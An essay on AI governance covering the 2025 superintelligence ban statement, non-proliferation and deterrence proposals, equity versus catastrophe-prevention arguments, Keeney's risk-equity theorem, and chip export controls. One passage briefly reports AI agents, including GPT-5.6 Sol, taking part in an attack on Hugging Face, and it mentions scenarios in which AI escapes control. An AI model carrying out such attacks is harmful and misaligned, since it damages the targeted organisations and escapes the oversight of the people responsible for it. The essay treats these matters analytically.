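In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a shorter and more drastic demand. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatories soon after the release, including eight Nobel laureates, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

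The range of signatories is partly due to the text. Its introduction mentions extinction, but also economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties and dignity, which equity-first writers worry about too. The prohibition is only one sentence long and leaves out the questions that would divide the signatories, such as who would enforce it and how anyone would establish a scientific consensus.

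*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a far more detailed programme. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and because no state could verify that its rivals had stopped. They propose deterrence between the great powers, competitiveness at home, and *non-proliferation*, which means stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons.

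The non-proliferation plan has three layers. The first is chips, which governments would treat "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations, and the chips could report their location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad. The second is the models' weights. Companies would guard these against terrorists and disloyal staff, but not against the best foreign spies, whom Hendrycks and colleagues think nobody can keep out without crippling the industry. States would also agree never to allow the open release of a model with expert-level virology skills. The third is screening what users ask of the models. Companies could give a virologist who proved a legitimate need access that they would deny to anonymous users.

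Several of these measures would place little burden on ordinary users. Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer liability to licences for AI developers, which partly answers the complaint that safety rules protect large companies. The chip controls are harder to reconcile with equity, because they would restrict access to chips even though Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries with more chips to outcompete the others economically. They aim the controls at "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. But they would build the chip licensing on existing bodies such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which would give Washington a large say in who counts as a pariah. They also want to keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront, an aim that few governments in the Global South share.

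Their deterrence plan could itself cause a catastrophe. A state that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would threaten to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, warns of military escalation. If data centres became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would be left. The paper also argues that deterrence could slow AI development but probably not stop it permanently.

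### Tiny probabilities and rough estimates

Spending a billion dollars to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% probability of making no difference to whether humanity survives. By contrast, if a new road barrier cuts the risk of death for each of 100 million drivers by 1 in 10,000, it will save about 10,000 lives, and the government can count them. Many people think it is reckless for a government to forgo lives it could almost certainly save in order to fund a gamble that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

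Defenders can reply that the danger isn't tiny. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 5%. One grant may barely reduce that risk, but a government's whole programme might reduce it noticeably, much as one vote rarely decides an election but a million often do. This reply works only to the extent that the programme's separate efforts combine to reduce the risk.

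The reductions in risk from separate measures don't fully add up. Shulman and Thornley give the example of two measures that would each halve a 1% risk. The first removes half a percentage point, and the second removes only another quarter of a point.

The estimates are a more serious problem. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that machine learning researchers' answers in an earlier survey shifted implausibly with slight changes in wording. Ord's 10% is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century and a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. AI has advanced so fast since then that the first number looks too low, but that progress is little evidence about the second. Rough numbers are enough to show that the risk deserves attention, but not to rank it above bed nets, because the ranking depends on how much a particular project would reduce the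 risk. Some projects, such as threats of sabotage, might increase it.

### Who gets to decide

Most of these estimates come from philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, who represent only themselves. Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists may try to persuade their fellow citizens, but should not press governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges in which survivors could rebuild. Tying spending to what citizens will pay limits experts' power, but it works less well between countries, because people in poor countries can pay less for safety even though they would die in the same catastrophe.

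The *Statement on Superintelligence* would give the public something closer to a veto, since the ban it calls for would stay in place without public support. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. These results show support for caution, but a government can't use them to decide how much to spend on it or what to give up for it.

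The public also depends on AI companies for the evidence. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, agreed the list of questions with them and had the right to redact non-public information. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. But they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

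## The case that the two goals support each other

Some advocates of the joint view think that neither goal can be fully reached without the other. Roytburg and Miller write that "a truly safe system must be just." But an AI system that reliably did whatever a dictator told it would be unjust even though it was fully under control. Advocates therefore have to show that the goals overlap in practice. They tend to treat three arguments as one, although each rests on different evidence. The arguments are that both kinds of harm have a common cause, that unfair societies are more vulnerable to disaster, and that people won't obey rules made by a few.

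### Common cause

A handful of AI companies are racing one another, and few outsiders can check what they do. Companies in a race save time and money on precautions that protect other people, such as controlling a data centre's pollution or testing a model's safety. If this leads to both unfairly distributed harm and catastrophic risk, laws that slow the race or hold companies responsible for damage should reduce both. The argument applies whether AI is overhyped or about to surpass human intelligence.

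Some researchers who worry mainly about catastrophe agree with much of this. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger describes existential risk as an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. Nobody has much reason to release a system that rarely does what it should, but as the system improves, it becomes profitable well before anyone has good grounds to trust it, and the incentive to release it is then huge. Casper, in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, notes that achieving the technical goals leading companies call necessary for preventing catastrophe could also earn them trillions of dollars. The industry's lobbying is further evidence, since the ten-year block on state AI laws that it sought in 2025 would have made it harder for states to regulate both biased hiring software and dangerous frontier models.

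Some harm doesn't come from the race, however, such as when police misuse face recognition or a terrorist uses a downloaded model.

The argument also fails when a policy slows the race by protecting whoever is winning it. Suppose a government bans training runs larger than any so far, except under a licence for which only the three leading companies qualify. Inspectors have fewer companies to watch, and no newcomer can speed up the race. But the three companies can raise their prices without worrying about a new competitor for years. Antitrust policy can have the opposite problem, because splitting one dominant developer into three weakens its hold on the market but adds two companies to the race.

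### Vulnerability

Disaster researchers distinguish a hazard, such as a volcanic eruption, from the number of people exposed to it, the fragility of what they depend on and the quality of the response. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise most work on existential risk for looking only at hazards. They point out that even a moderate eruption could be catastrophic if it disabled critical infrastructure. If unequal and badly governed societies are more fragile and respond worse, making them fairer lowers catastrophic risk even when the hazards stay the same.

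Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that the harm AI does now affects how vulnerable a society will be to more advanced systems. For example, people who have come to distrust every health warning because of AI-made disinformation would cope badly with an engineered pandemic.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence comes from research on politics. Democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and they make war less likely. One study of natural disasters found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, after controlling for the disaster's size and severity. This is decent evidence that accountable government saves lives, but it has little bearing on economic equality and none on AI. Cremer and Kemp also cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who argues that inequality within countries grows until a war, pandemic, revolution or state collapse reduces it. Even if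 he is right, that doesn't show that inequality causes catastrophes.

Resilience helps only against disasters that leave survivors. Good clinics and paid sick leave, which are worth having for fairness alone, would slow an engineered pandemic, but they would do nothing against AI systems that had taken control of the world's armies. Wider access to AI can even make a country more vulnerable, because a cyberattack does more damage once hospitals, banks and power grids all depend on the same few systems.

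### Legitimacy

Chips, model weights and researchers can cross borders, so limits on dangerous AI need cooperation from many governments and companies. People tend to resist rules that others made for them, especially if the rules seem to protect the rule-makers' lead. On this argument, a safety regime designed by a few rich countries will be evaded, and anyone who wants it to work should share the decisions, and perhaps AI's benefits, to win others' consent.

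Outsiders might understandably be suspicious. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act to increase its own power, whatever its members' motives. There is less evidence that sharing decisions leads to compliance. The Latin American states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention had not signed it by July 2025.

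Wide consent also matters less when few actors can build a dangerous technology. Stix and Maas describe how scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, which bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries that mattered. As long as only a few American and Chinese companies can train frontier models, a deal between those two governments might likewise work without anyone else's approval, though it would weaken as training became cheaper. Seeking wide consent can also make rules less strict, since each additional government that must approve a rule can water it down.

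### Who may choose the risks

Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, object to rule by a few on moral as well as practical grounds, because they think people who would bear a risk should help decide whether to take it. They criticize the "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism, total utilitarianism (the view that the right act produces the most total well-being) and transhumanism (the view that there is value in moving beyond human biology). Its original definition of existential risk includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of sustainable, equal life without major technical progress is an existential catastrophe, as is extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would accept this, and note that even among philosophers, one survey found that only 23.6% were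 consequentialists, a broader group than utilitarians.

Cremer and Kemp also fear what governments might do in the name of survival. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for the habit of using emergencies to justify powers that then become permanent. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and because of the danger of sudden nuclear war, the president alone can order a launch. The threat of human extinction would give governments an even stronger pretext for such powers. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of risks from theories about the ideal future, and to submit their policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They argue that a diverse group makes fewer mistakes than a like-minded elite, and that citizens would block plans to sacrifice them for a distant utopia.

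One reply is that people can fear catastrophe without being techno-utopians. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophe holds even if it counts only Americans alive today, and Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction.

Critics also doubt the assemblies. A crowd judges well only if its members don't all err in the same direction, and voters may share a bias towards their own country and generation. Democracies choose to delegate some decisions, such as setting interest rates. No assembly could have met in time to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. These are good reasons not to let assemblies manage emergencies, but assemblies could still set limits in advance and leave experts to work within them. People who put preventing catastrophe first may have less to fear from this than they expect. Cremer and Kemp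 cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change.

### "AI safety on whose terms?"

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, approached the joint view by defining safety broadly. According to Lazar's summary in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, their article *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, July 2023) opposed a narrowly technical approach and called for "sociotechnical" safety, which studies AI together with the institutions around it. For instance, a hiring system might pass every laboratory test and still do harm because the employer gives rejected applicants no way to appeal. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes the article's claim that unchecked digital technologies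 serve power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy. The article continues, "Making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too."

Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT made a more technical argument for participation at a Stanford workshop that Lazar helped organise, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*. He started from a standard worry in AI safety, that a system will maximise a measurable stand-in for what people want and damage whatever the measure leaves out. The measure is likely to leave out the interests of people who weren't consulted, so the same worry is a reason to consult more widely.

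Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a small trial at the workshop in which members of the public, recruited online, wrote principles for fine-tuning a model. The resulting model did modestly better on bias tests than one tuned on researchers' principles. This suggests that public participation can make models fairer, though it doesn't show that participation makes them less likely to cause a catastrophe.

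### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on why

Stix and Maas think the two sides can cooperate without sharing a theory. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people back the same policy for different reasons and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. It suits cases where the disagreement looks intractable for now and a shared practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one precedent and suggest four areas for such agreements in AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from manipulation by opaque systems.

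A human rights lawyer and a researcher worried about catastrophe might both support a ban on AI weapons that attack people without a human decision. The lawyer might support it because civilians would suffer from the weapons' mistakes and nobody would be held responsible. The researcher might support it because two automated armies could turn a skirmish into a war before anyone could stop them. They can campaign together even if they disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control.

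Suppose a government offers a compromise in which AI draws up lists of targets and an officer approves each one in a few seconds. The researcher might accept this, since a person could still halt an escalation, but the lawyer would not, because the officer has no time to catch mistakes. Stix and Maas call such agreements "brittle" because partners who skip the theory also skip the question of where their agreement ends. They also warn that an early deal can cut short a debate that might have led both sides to a better policy.

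Their other worry is that partners will agree only on vague principles that commit nobody to anything. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 will test this. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, lists faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive organisations among the declaration's backers. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the declaration has 34 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and corporate accountability. It is impressive that Steve Bannon and labour unions can agree on those themes, but it is unclear whether they would agree on a bill that says which companies are liable, and for how much.

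### Borrowed language and diluted aims

Equity-first critics fear that a joint agenda will adopt their language but leave out their demands. In a November 2023 speech, US Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals, communities and vulnerable people. Many people applauded, but *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) objected that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". The Bletchley Declaration is a better example of what the critics fear, since it mentions fairness and bias but leaves both out of its agenda.

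Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and some safety organisations of replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones, which makes it easier for armies to adopt AI that falls below the usual standards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour "critical bridging" between ethics and safety, warn that people in one field can use the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own priorities.

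Critics who put catastrophic risk first fear that adding other goals will dilute the work on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that extinction and biased bank loans are different problems and need different names. Albergotti agrees, and asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Someone who attended a meeting of White House advisers on the subject worried that protection against bioweapons would lose conservative support if it were bundled with content moderation.

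Nelson answers that AI safety always had a broad meaning and that the UK government narrowed it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging every effort to prevent AI's harms on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions. Both replies are about what "safety" should cover, but the critics are mainly worried about staff, time and political support. The Geneva dialogue gives some support to that worry, since delegations there had far more to offer on access than on security. But a government can pursue the two goals through different offices, and auditing a bank's lending software needs different experts from testing an AI model for bioweapons risks anyway.

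### A test for particular policies

The overlap varies so much between measures that it helps to compare each policy's likely effects with what would happen without it. There are three main possibilities.

- **It advances both goals.** If developers had to let outsiders investigate serious incidents and publish the findings, safety researchers would get warnings and injured people would get evidence.
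- **It advances one goal at no cost to the other.** Training in digital skills makes access fairer and has little effect on catastrophic risk.
- **It advances one goal at the other's expense.** A licence that only the three leading companies can obtain may slow dangerous development, but it entrenches those companies.

Policies compete for money, staff and political attention, so a training fund financed by cutting safety tests belongs in the last group. Design matters too, since the licence would be less unfair if the three companies had to sell access to everyone on equal terms. People will also classify some policies differently because they disagree about facts, such as how much a freely available model would help someone make a biological weapon. In those cases they need evidence more than a shared moral theory.

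## Equal risk and catastrophe in moral theory

If fairness logically required accepting larger disasters, no licence or treaty, however well designed, could fully satisfy both goals. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that one kind of fairness, the equal sharing of a risk of death, does conflict with an aversion to catastrophes. But his proof depends on assumptions that most AI policy choices don't satisfy.

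### Two people and one expected death

Suppose a hazard threatens two people and a government can only choose how to divide the risk between them. In option A, one named person dies for certain and the other is safe. In option B, each person gets a separate coin toss and dies if it lands tails. The expected number of deaths is one in both options, but B has a 1/4 chance that nobody dies, a 1/2 chance that one person dies and a 1/4 chance that both die.

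Many people would call B fairer because it doesn't single anyone out. Now suppose the government cares only about the number of deaths, and let u(n) be the value it gives to an outcome with n deaths. It prefers B to A only if

¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1),

which simplifies to u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1). In words, going from no deaths to one must be worse than going from one to two. Someone averse to catastrophe thinks the opposite, that the second death is worse than the first. If two deaths are three times as bad as one, with scores of 0, −1 and −3 for zero, one and two deaths, A scores −1 and B scores −1.25. The government should then let the named person die.

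The conflict arises even when no one faces certain death. If two people face independent risks p and q, the chance that both die is p × q, which for a fixed total risk is highest when p and q are equal. Moving from a 75%/25% split to 50%/50% raises the chance of two deaths from 3/16 to 4/16, and raises the chance of no deaths by the same amount. Sharing independent risks more equally always makes both extremes more likely, and a catastrophe-averse government gives more weight to the bad one.

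### Fair chances and equal outcomes

Two other options give each person a 50% risk of death. In option C, a single coin flip determines whether both live or both die. In option D, a coin flip determines which of them dies.

| Option | Each person's risk | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a named person dies | 100% and 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B: separate coins | 50% each | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
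| C: one coin for both | 50% each | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| D: a coin picks the victim | 50% each | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes the fairness of the process (*ex ante* equity) from the fairness of how the deaths are eventually distributed (*ex post* equity). B, C and D give both people equal chances. Only C guarantees them the same outcome, but it is also the option most likely to kill everyone.

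Option D shows a weakness in Keeney's set-up. Exactly one person dies under both A and D, so a government that cares only about the number of deaths must be indifferent between them, even though A settles in advance who will die. Anyone who prefers D to A cares about something besides the number of deaths, and can choose D to give people equal chances without risking two deaths.

This also makes the first survey on the question hard to interpret. Hammerton and colleagues (1982, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*) asked people to choose between the certain death of one member of a group and an independent risk of death for every member. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reports that 100 of the 118 respondents accepted the certain death of one person to save the other 99, rather than give all 100 a 1% risk. But the victim had not yet been identified,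 so respondents may have thought everyone had an equal chance of dying under either option. In a later version of the study, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

Most of the surveys Rheinberger and Treich review found no aversion to catastrophe. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25–30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the opposite. But most of these studies asked about risks to fewer than 1,000 people, and the answers could change with the wording, so they are poor evidence of what people think about losing billions of lives.

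The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in which a shared fate seems clearly better. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they fly separately, one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that they all survive and a 25% chance that they all die. Each person's risk is 25% either way, but flying together nearly eliminates the chance that some of them will be left to grieve for the others, so Schelling thought they should share a plane. By contrast, the US president and vice president don't travel together, because the country needs one of them to survive.

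Extinction, like the family's crash, leaves nobody better off than anyone else, so equality alone can't explain why it is bad. Someone who cared only about equal outcomes would prefer a 50% chance of extinction to the certain death of half of humanity, though hardly anyone cares only about that. An explanation of why extinction is bad has to include the lives lost and perhaps the future lost with them.

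Looking only at people's chances can also mean overlooking inequality that is certain to occur. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines a change in climate that will either help people near the poles and hurt those near the equator, or do the reverse. Each person's expected well-being might be no lower than before, even though the world is sure to become much more unequal. Someone who cares only about the distribution of expectations must then call the change harmless. Principles of fairness cannot all hold at once, even when only two people are at risk. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six such principles and worked out which are compatible.

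### Extra weight for the worse off

Many people who care about distribution are less interested in equality itself than in helping those who have least. *Prioritarianism* is the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is. A simple version adds up the square roots of each person's well-being. Raising someone from 25 to 36 then counts as much as raising someone from 81 to 100, since each adds one to the total.

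When outcomes are uncertain, it matters what prioritarians apply this weighting to. Ex ante prioritarians apply it to each person's expected well-being, while ex post prioritarians apply it to each person's well-being in each possible outcome and then average over the outcomes.

Fleurbaey defends a third method, which uses the *equally distributed equivalent*. This is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. If one person is at 25 and another at 81, the square roots are 5 and 9. Their average is 7, so the equivalent level is 49, which is below the ordinary average of 53. The method finds this level for each outcome and averages the results.

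If life counts as 1 and death as 0, the four options get these scores:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey's method | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Aversion to catastrophe (0, −1, −3) | −1 | −1.25 | −1.5 | −1 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Ex ante prioritarians object to condemning a named person but are indifferent to whether the two people share a fate. Ex post prioritarians rank all four options equally. Fleurbaey's ranking is the reverse of the catastrophe-averse one, with C at the top and A and D at the bottom.

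Fleurbaey accepts this. He argues that if everyone is certain to share the same fate, the population is like one person taking a risk, and a government should respect that person's view of whether the risk is worth taking. He thinks "catastrophe avoidance" appeals to people only because they worry that a disaster for one generation might prevent later ones from existing. His model excludes that possibility because it assumes a population of fixed size that contains everyone who matters, including future generations. That assumption is reasonable for a coin toss affecting two people, but extinction changes how many people will ever exist, so his argument gives no reason to be relaxed about it.

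The legal scholar Matthew Adler objects instead that, under Fleurbaey's method, the ranking of two policies can depend on people whom neither policy affects. In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025), he gives an example in which changing the well-being of an unaffected man, Ernie, reverses the ranking of two policies for Charles and Deb. Even the well-being of the dead can affect the ranking. Fleurbaey replies that it is sensible to worry about future generations ending up worse off than their ancestors, as advocates of sustainability do. Adler prefers the ex post method, under which sharing a fate is neither good nor bad in itself.

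### Poor people now and richer people later

Equity-first writers usually write about income, access and power rather than about dividing a risk of death. On those subjects, prioritarianism seems to favour poor people alive today. If economic growth continues, future people will be richer, and with the square-root weighting an extra unit of well-being counts about twice as much for someone at 25 as for someone at 100. This is a good reason not to ask poor people to make sacrifices so that their descendants can be richer still.

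Preventing extinction does much more than make rich people slightly richer. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (2017) argues that when extinction is possible, the most relevant trade-off may be between present consumption and "the mere existence of future generations". According to the Paris School of Economics' summary of the paper, *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?*, people who disagree about redistribution between generations might therefore still agree on an ambitious climate policy.

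The same weighting can be applied to whole lives. Suppose that never existing counts as zero and that a future person would have a life worth 100. That person's existence then adds 10 to the weighted total, about as much as moving a hundred poor people from 25 to 26 each. The ratio is also a hundred to one without weighting. With these numbers, the weighting halves the importance of making future people richer but barely changes the importance of their existing.

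Many people reject the first step, because someone who never exists can't be deprived of anything. For them, the case against extinction rests mainly on the deaths of people already alive, as in Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis.

Even among people alive now, extra weight for the worse off doesn't always favour taking risks to help the poor. Suppose half the population has a well-being of 81 and the other half 25. Wider access to AI would raise the poorer half to 36, but it might also kill everyone, which counts as zero. Someone who adds up well-being without weighting it should accept up to a 9.4% chance of killing everyone. For an ex post prioritarian the limit is lower, at 6.7%, because the dead are worse off than the poor. If access instead raised the poorer half from 4 to 16, the limit would be 12.4% without the weighting and 15.4% for the prioritarian. The numbers are invented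 and ignore future generations, but they show that the effect of the weighting depends on how badly off the poor already are.

Adler shows that both ex ante and ex post prioritarians give relatively more priority than utilitarians to protecting the young, since someone who dies in childhood has had very little life. The earlier cost-per-life comparison counted every death equally. Bed nets mainly save young children, so a prioritarian would favour them more, relative to measures that protect all ages, than that comparison would justify.

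### Which assumptions carry the result

Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent, that the expected number of deaths is fixed, and that only the number of deaths counts. It also does not account for who receives the benefits.

Independence is the least realistic assumption for the disasters that worry catastrophe-first writers, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, because these would threaten millions of people through a common cause. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, conclude that Keeney's result has limited relevance to real catastrophes, and work out when it extends to dependent risks. Rheinberger and Treich explain that the conflict persists if moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one doesn't make their fates less correlated. The conflict doesn't arise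 in Option D because equalizing the risks also ensures that one person lives whenever the other dies.

When risks are independent, equalising them usually conflicts only slightly with avoiding catastrophe. In one study that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% risk of death, or favour half of them, leaving 50 with a 5% risk and 50 with a 15% risk. All but one chose equal doses, which raised the standard deviation of the number of deaths only from 2.96 to 3.00. In larger groups, the number of deaths is even more predictable relative to its average. If a million people each face an independent 1-in-1,000 risk, the toll will almost always be within 100 of the expected 1,000.

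For AI policy, it therefore matters more whether people depend on the same systems than whether they face the same risk. Suppose that ten countries each have a 10% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down their hospitals. If they all use the same security software and a single flaw would expose every hospital, there is a 10% chance that all ten countries lose their hospitals at once. With separate systems that fail independently, that chance is one in ten billion. Either way, the countries face equal risks, and on average one of them loses its hospitals. A government could reduce the danger of catastrophe by using a greater variety of software, without making anyone's risk less equal. (It would have to accept that at least one country's hospitals would probably fail, since the chance of that rises from 10% to 65%.)

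The expected number of deaths isn't usually fixed in AI policy. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, for example, is meant to lower the total risk, not to move it from one person to another. In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) compares several distributions of risk from contaminated food with a regulation that makes the food safe at an equal cost to everyone. He considers four aims: avoiding catastrophe, equalizing outcomes, equalizing expectations and reducing each person's risk. The ranking of the unregulated distributions depends on the aim, but regulation comes first or joint first under all four.

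AI rules rarely burden everyone equally. In *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney points out that with projects such as power plants, a small group often bears the risk while others receive the benefits. Similarly, restricting exports of AI chips might lower the risk of catastrophe for everyone while leaving some countries poorer than they would otherwise be. Whether that is justified depends on how much the restriction reduces the risk, how much those countries lose, and whether anyone compensates them, so the theorem can't settle it.

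## Access to computing power

How much a chip restriction harms a poorer country depends on which chips it stops and whether anyone there could have bought and used them. Researchers can roughly estimate both, because compute is much easier to measure than the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes four properties that make compute useful to governments. A large AI data centre is hard to hide, since it holds thousands of specialised chips and draws a great deal of power. A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a trained model. Officials can count compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP). And very few companies can make the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,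 2025) estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

These properties suit both agendas. A government that can count chips and decide who gets them can cap the largest training runs or reserve chips for universities in Nairobi. Sastry and colleagues list both kinds of policy, though they disagree among themselves about which are desirable. But restricting compute is much cheaper than distributing it, because a government can restrict it by publishing a rule, while supplying it means paying for chips, electricity and staff every year. That probably helps explain why governments have got further with restriction.

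### How much compute Africa needs

US and Chinese companies control most of the world's AI data centre capacity, but figures for poorer countries are much scarcer. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Shikoh Gitau, founder of the Kenyan technology company Qhala, said that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to only about 5% of that, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). A GPU-hour is one hour of work by a GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models.

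Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice a training run might get 4×10¹⁴ useful operations out of it, so Africa's yearly need comes to

2,500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10¹⁴ = 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP.

A year's worth of African computing is under 4% of a single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that leading developers have already passed. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do the same amount of computing in 25 hours.

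But the estimate looks too low. Only 285 chips running non-stop would supply 2.5 million hours in a year. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 chips, the 285 chips would cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed. And if Africa has only 5% of what it needs, its 1.5 billion people have the equivalent of 14 chips running non-stop, which is surely less than the continent really has.

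Gitau's figure of 2.5 million hours may cover only projects that are ready to use the chips now, or only some kinds of user. India, which has about as many people as Africa, is assembling a public pool of more than 38,000 GPUs, which could supply 133 times as many hours. It is therefore safest to treat Gitau's figure as a minimum. The forecast of 7.5 million hours for the next three years could mean either growth to that level or the total for three years at the present level, so it doesn't help much.

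Countries need computing power to run AI systems as well as to train them. As AI agents take over more work, a country's share of the benefits will depend partly on how many agents it can afford to run. Countries without enough chips of their own will have to rent them, usually from the same few corporations.

### How governments restrict compute

Governments can use four main tools.

- **Export controls.** Officials list the chips they want to control by performance, and exporters must apply for a licence before sending them to certain countries or customers. The US government claims authority even over chips made abroad if they depend on American technology, so its licensing rules reach most of the world's supply.
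- **Compute thresholds.** A developer adds up the operations in a training run and takes on legal duties if the total passes a set figure. Under the EU's AI Act, the figure for the strictest duties is 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. Developers above the line may go ahead if they meet the duties.
- **Caps.** A cap uses the same count but prohibits any larger run. Enforcing one against a secretive government would take a register of chips, inspectors in data centres, and checks such as measuring power use or rerunning a sample of the declared work.
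- **Checks on cloud customers.** A company that rents out chips finds out who owns each large customer, who will actually use the chips, and whether the customer plans to pass the access on.

These tools burden different groups. A threshold of 10²⁶ doesn't burden small developers, because they will never get near it. Customer checks create fixed costs, such as software and compliance staff, which are harder for a small data centre operator to absorb than for Amazon. Of the four tools, only export controls are designed to depend on nationality.

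### US export rules, 2025–2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to computing power. The bureau justified the controls by citing national security and foreign policy. The top-tier countries listed by the legal news service JD Supra were all rich, and included Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier consisted of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Sudan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Nearly all other countries, including Kenya, India and Brazil, were in the middle tier.

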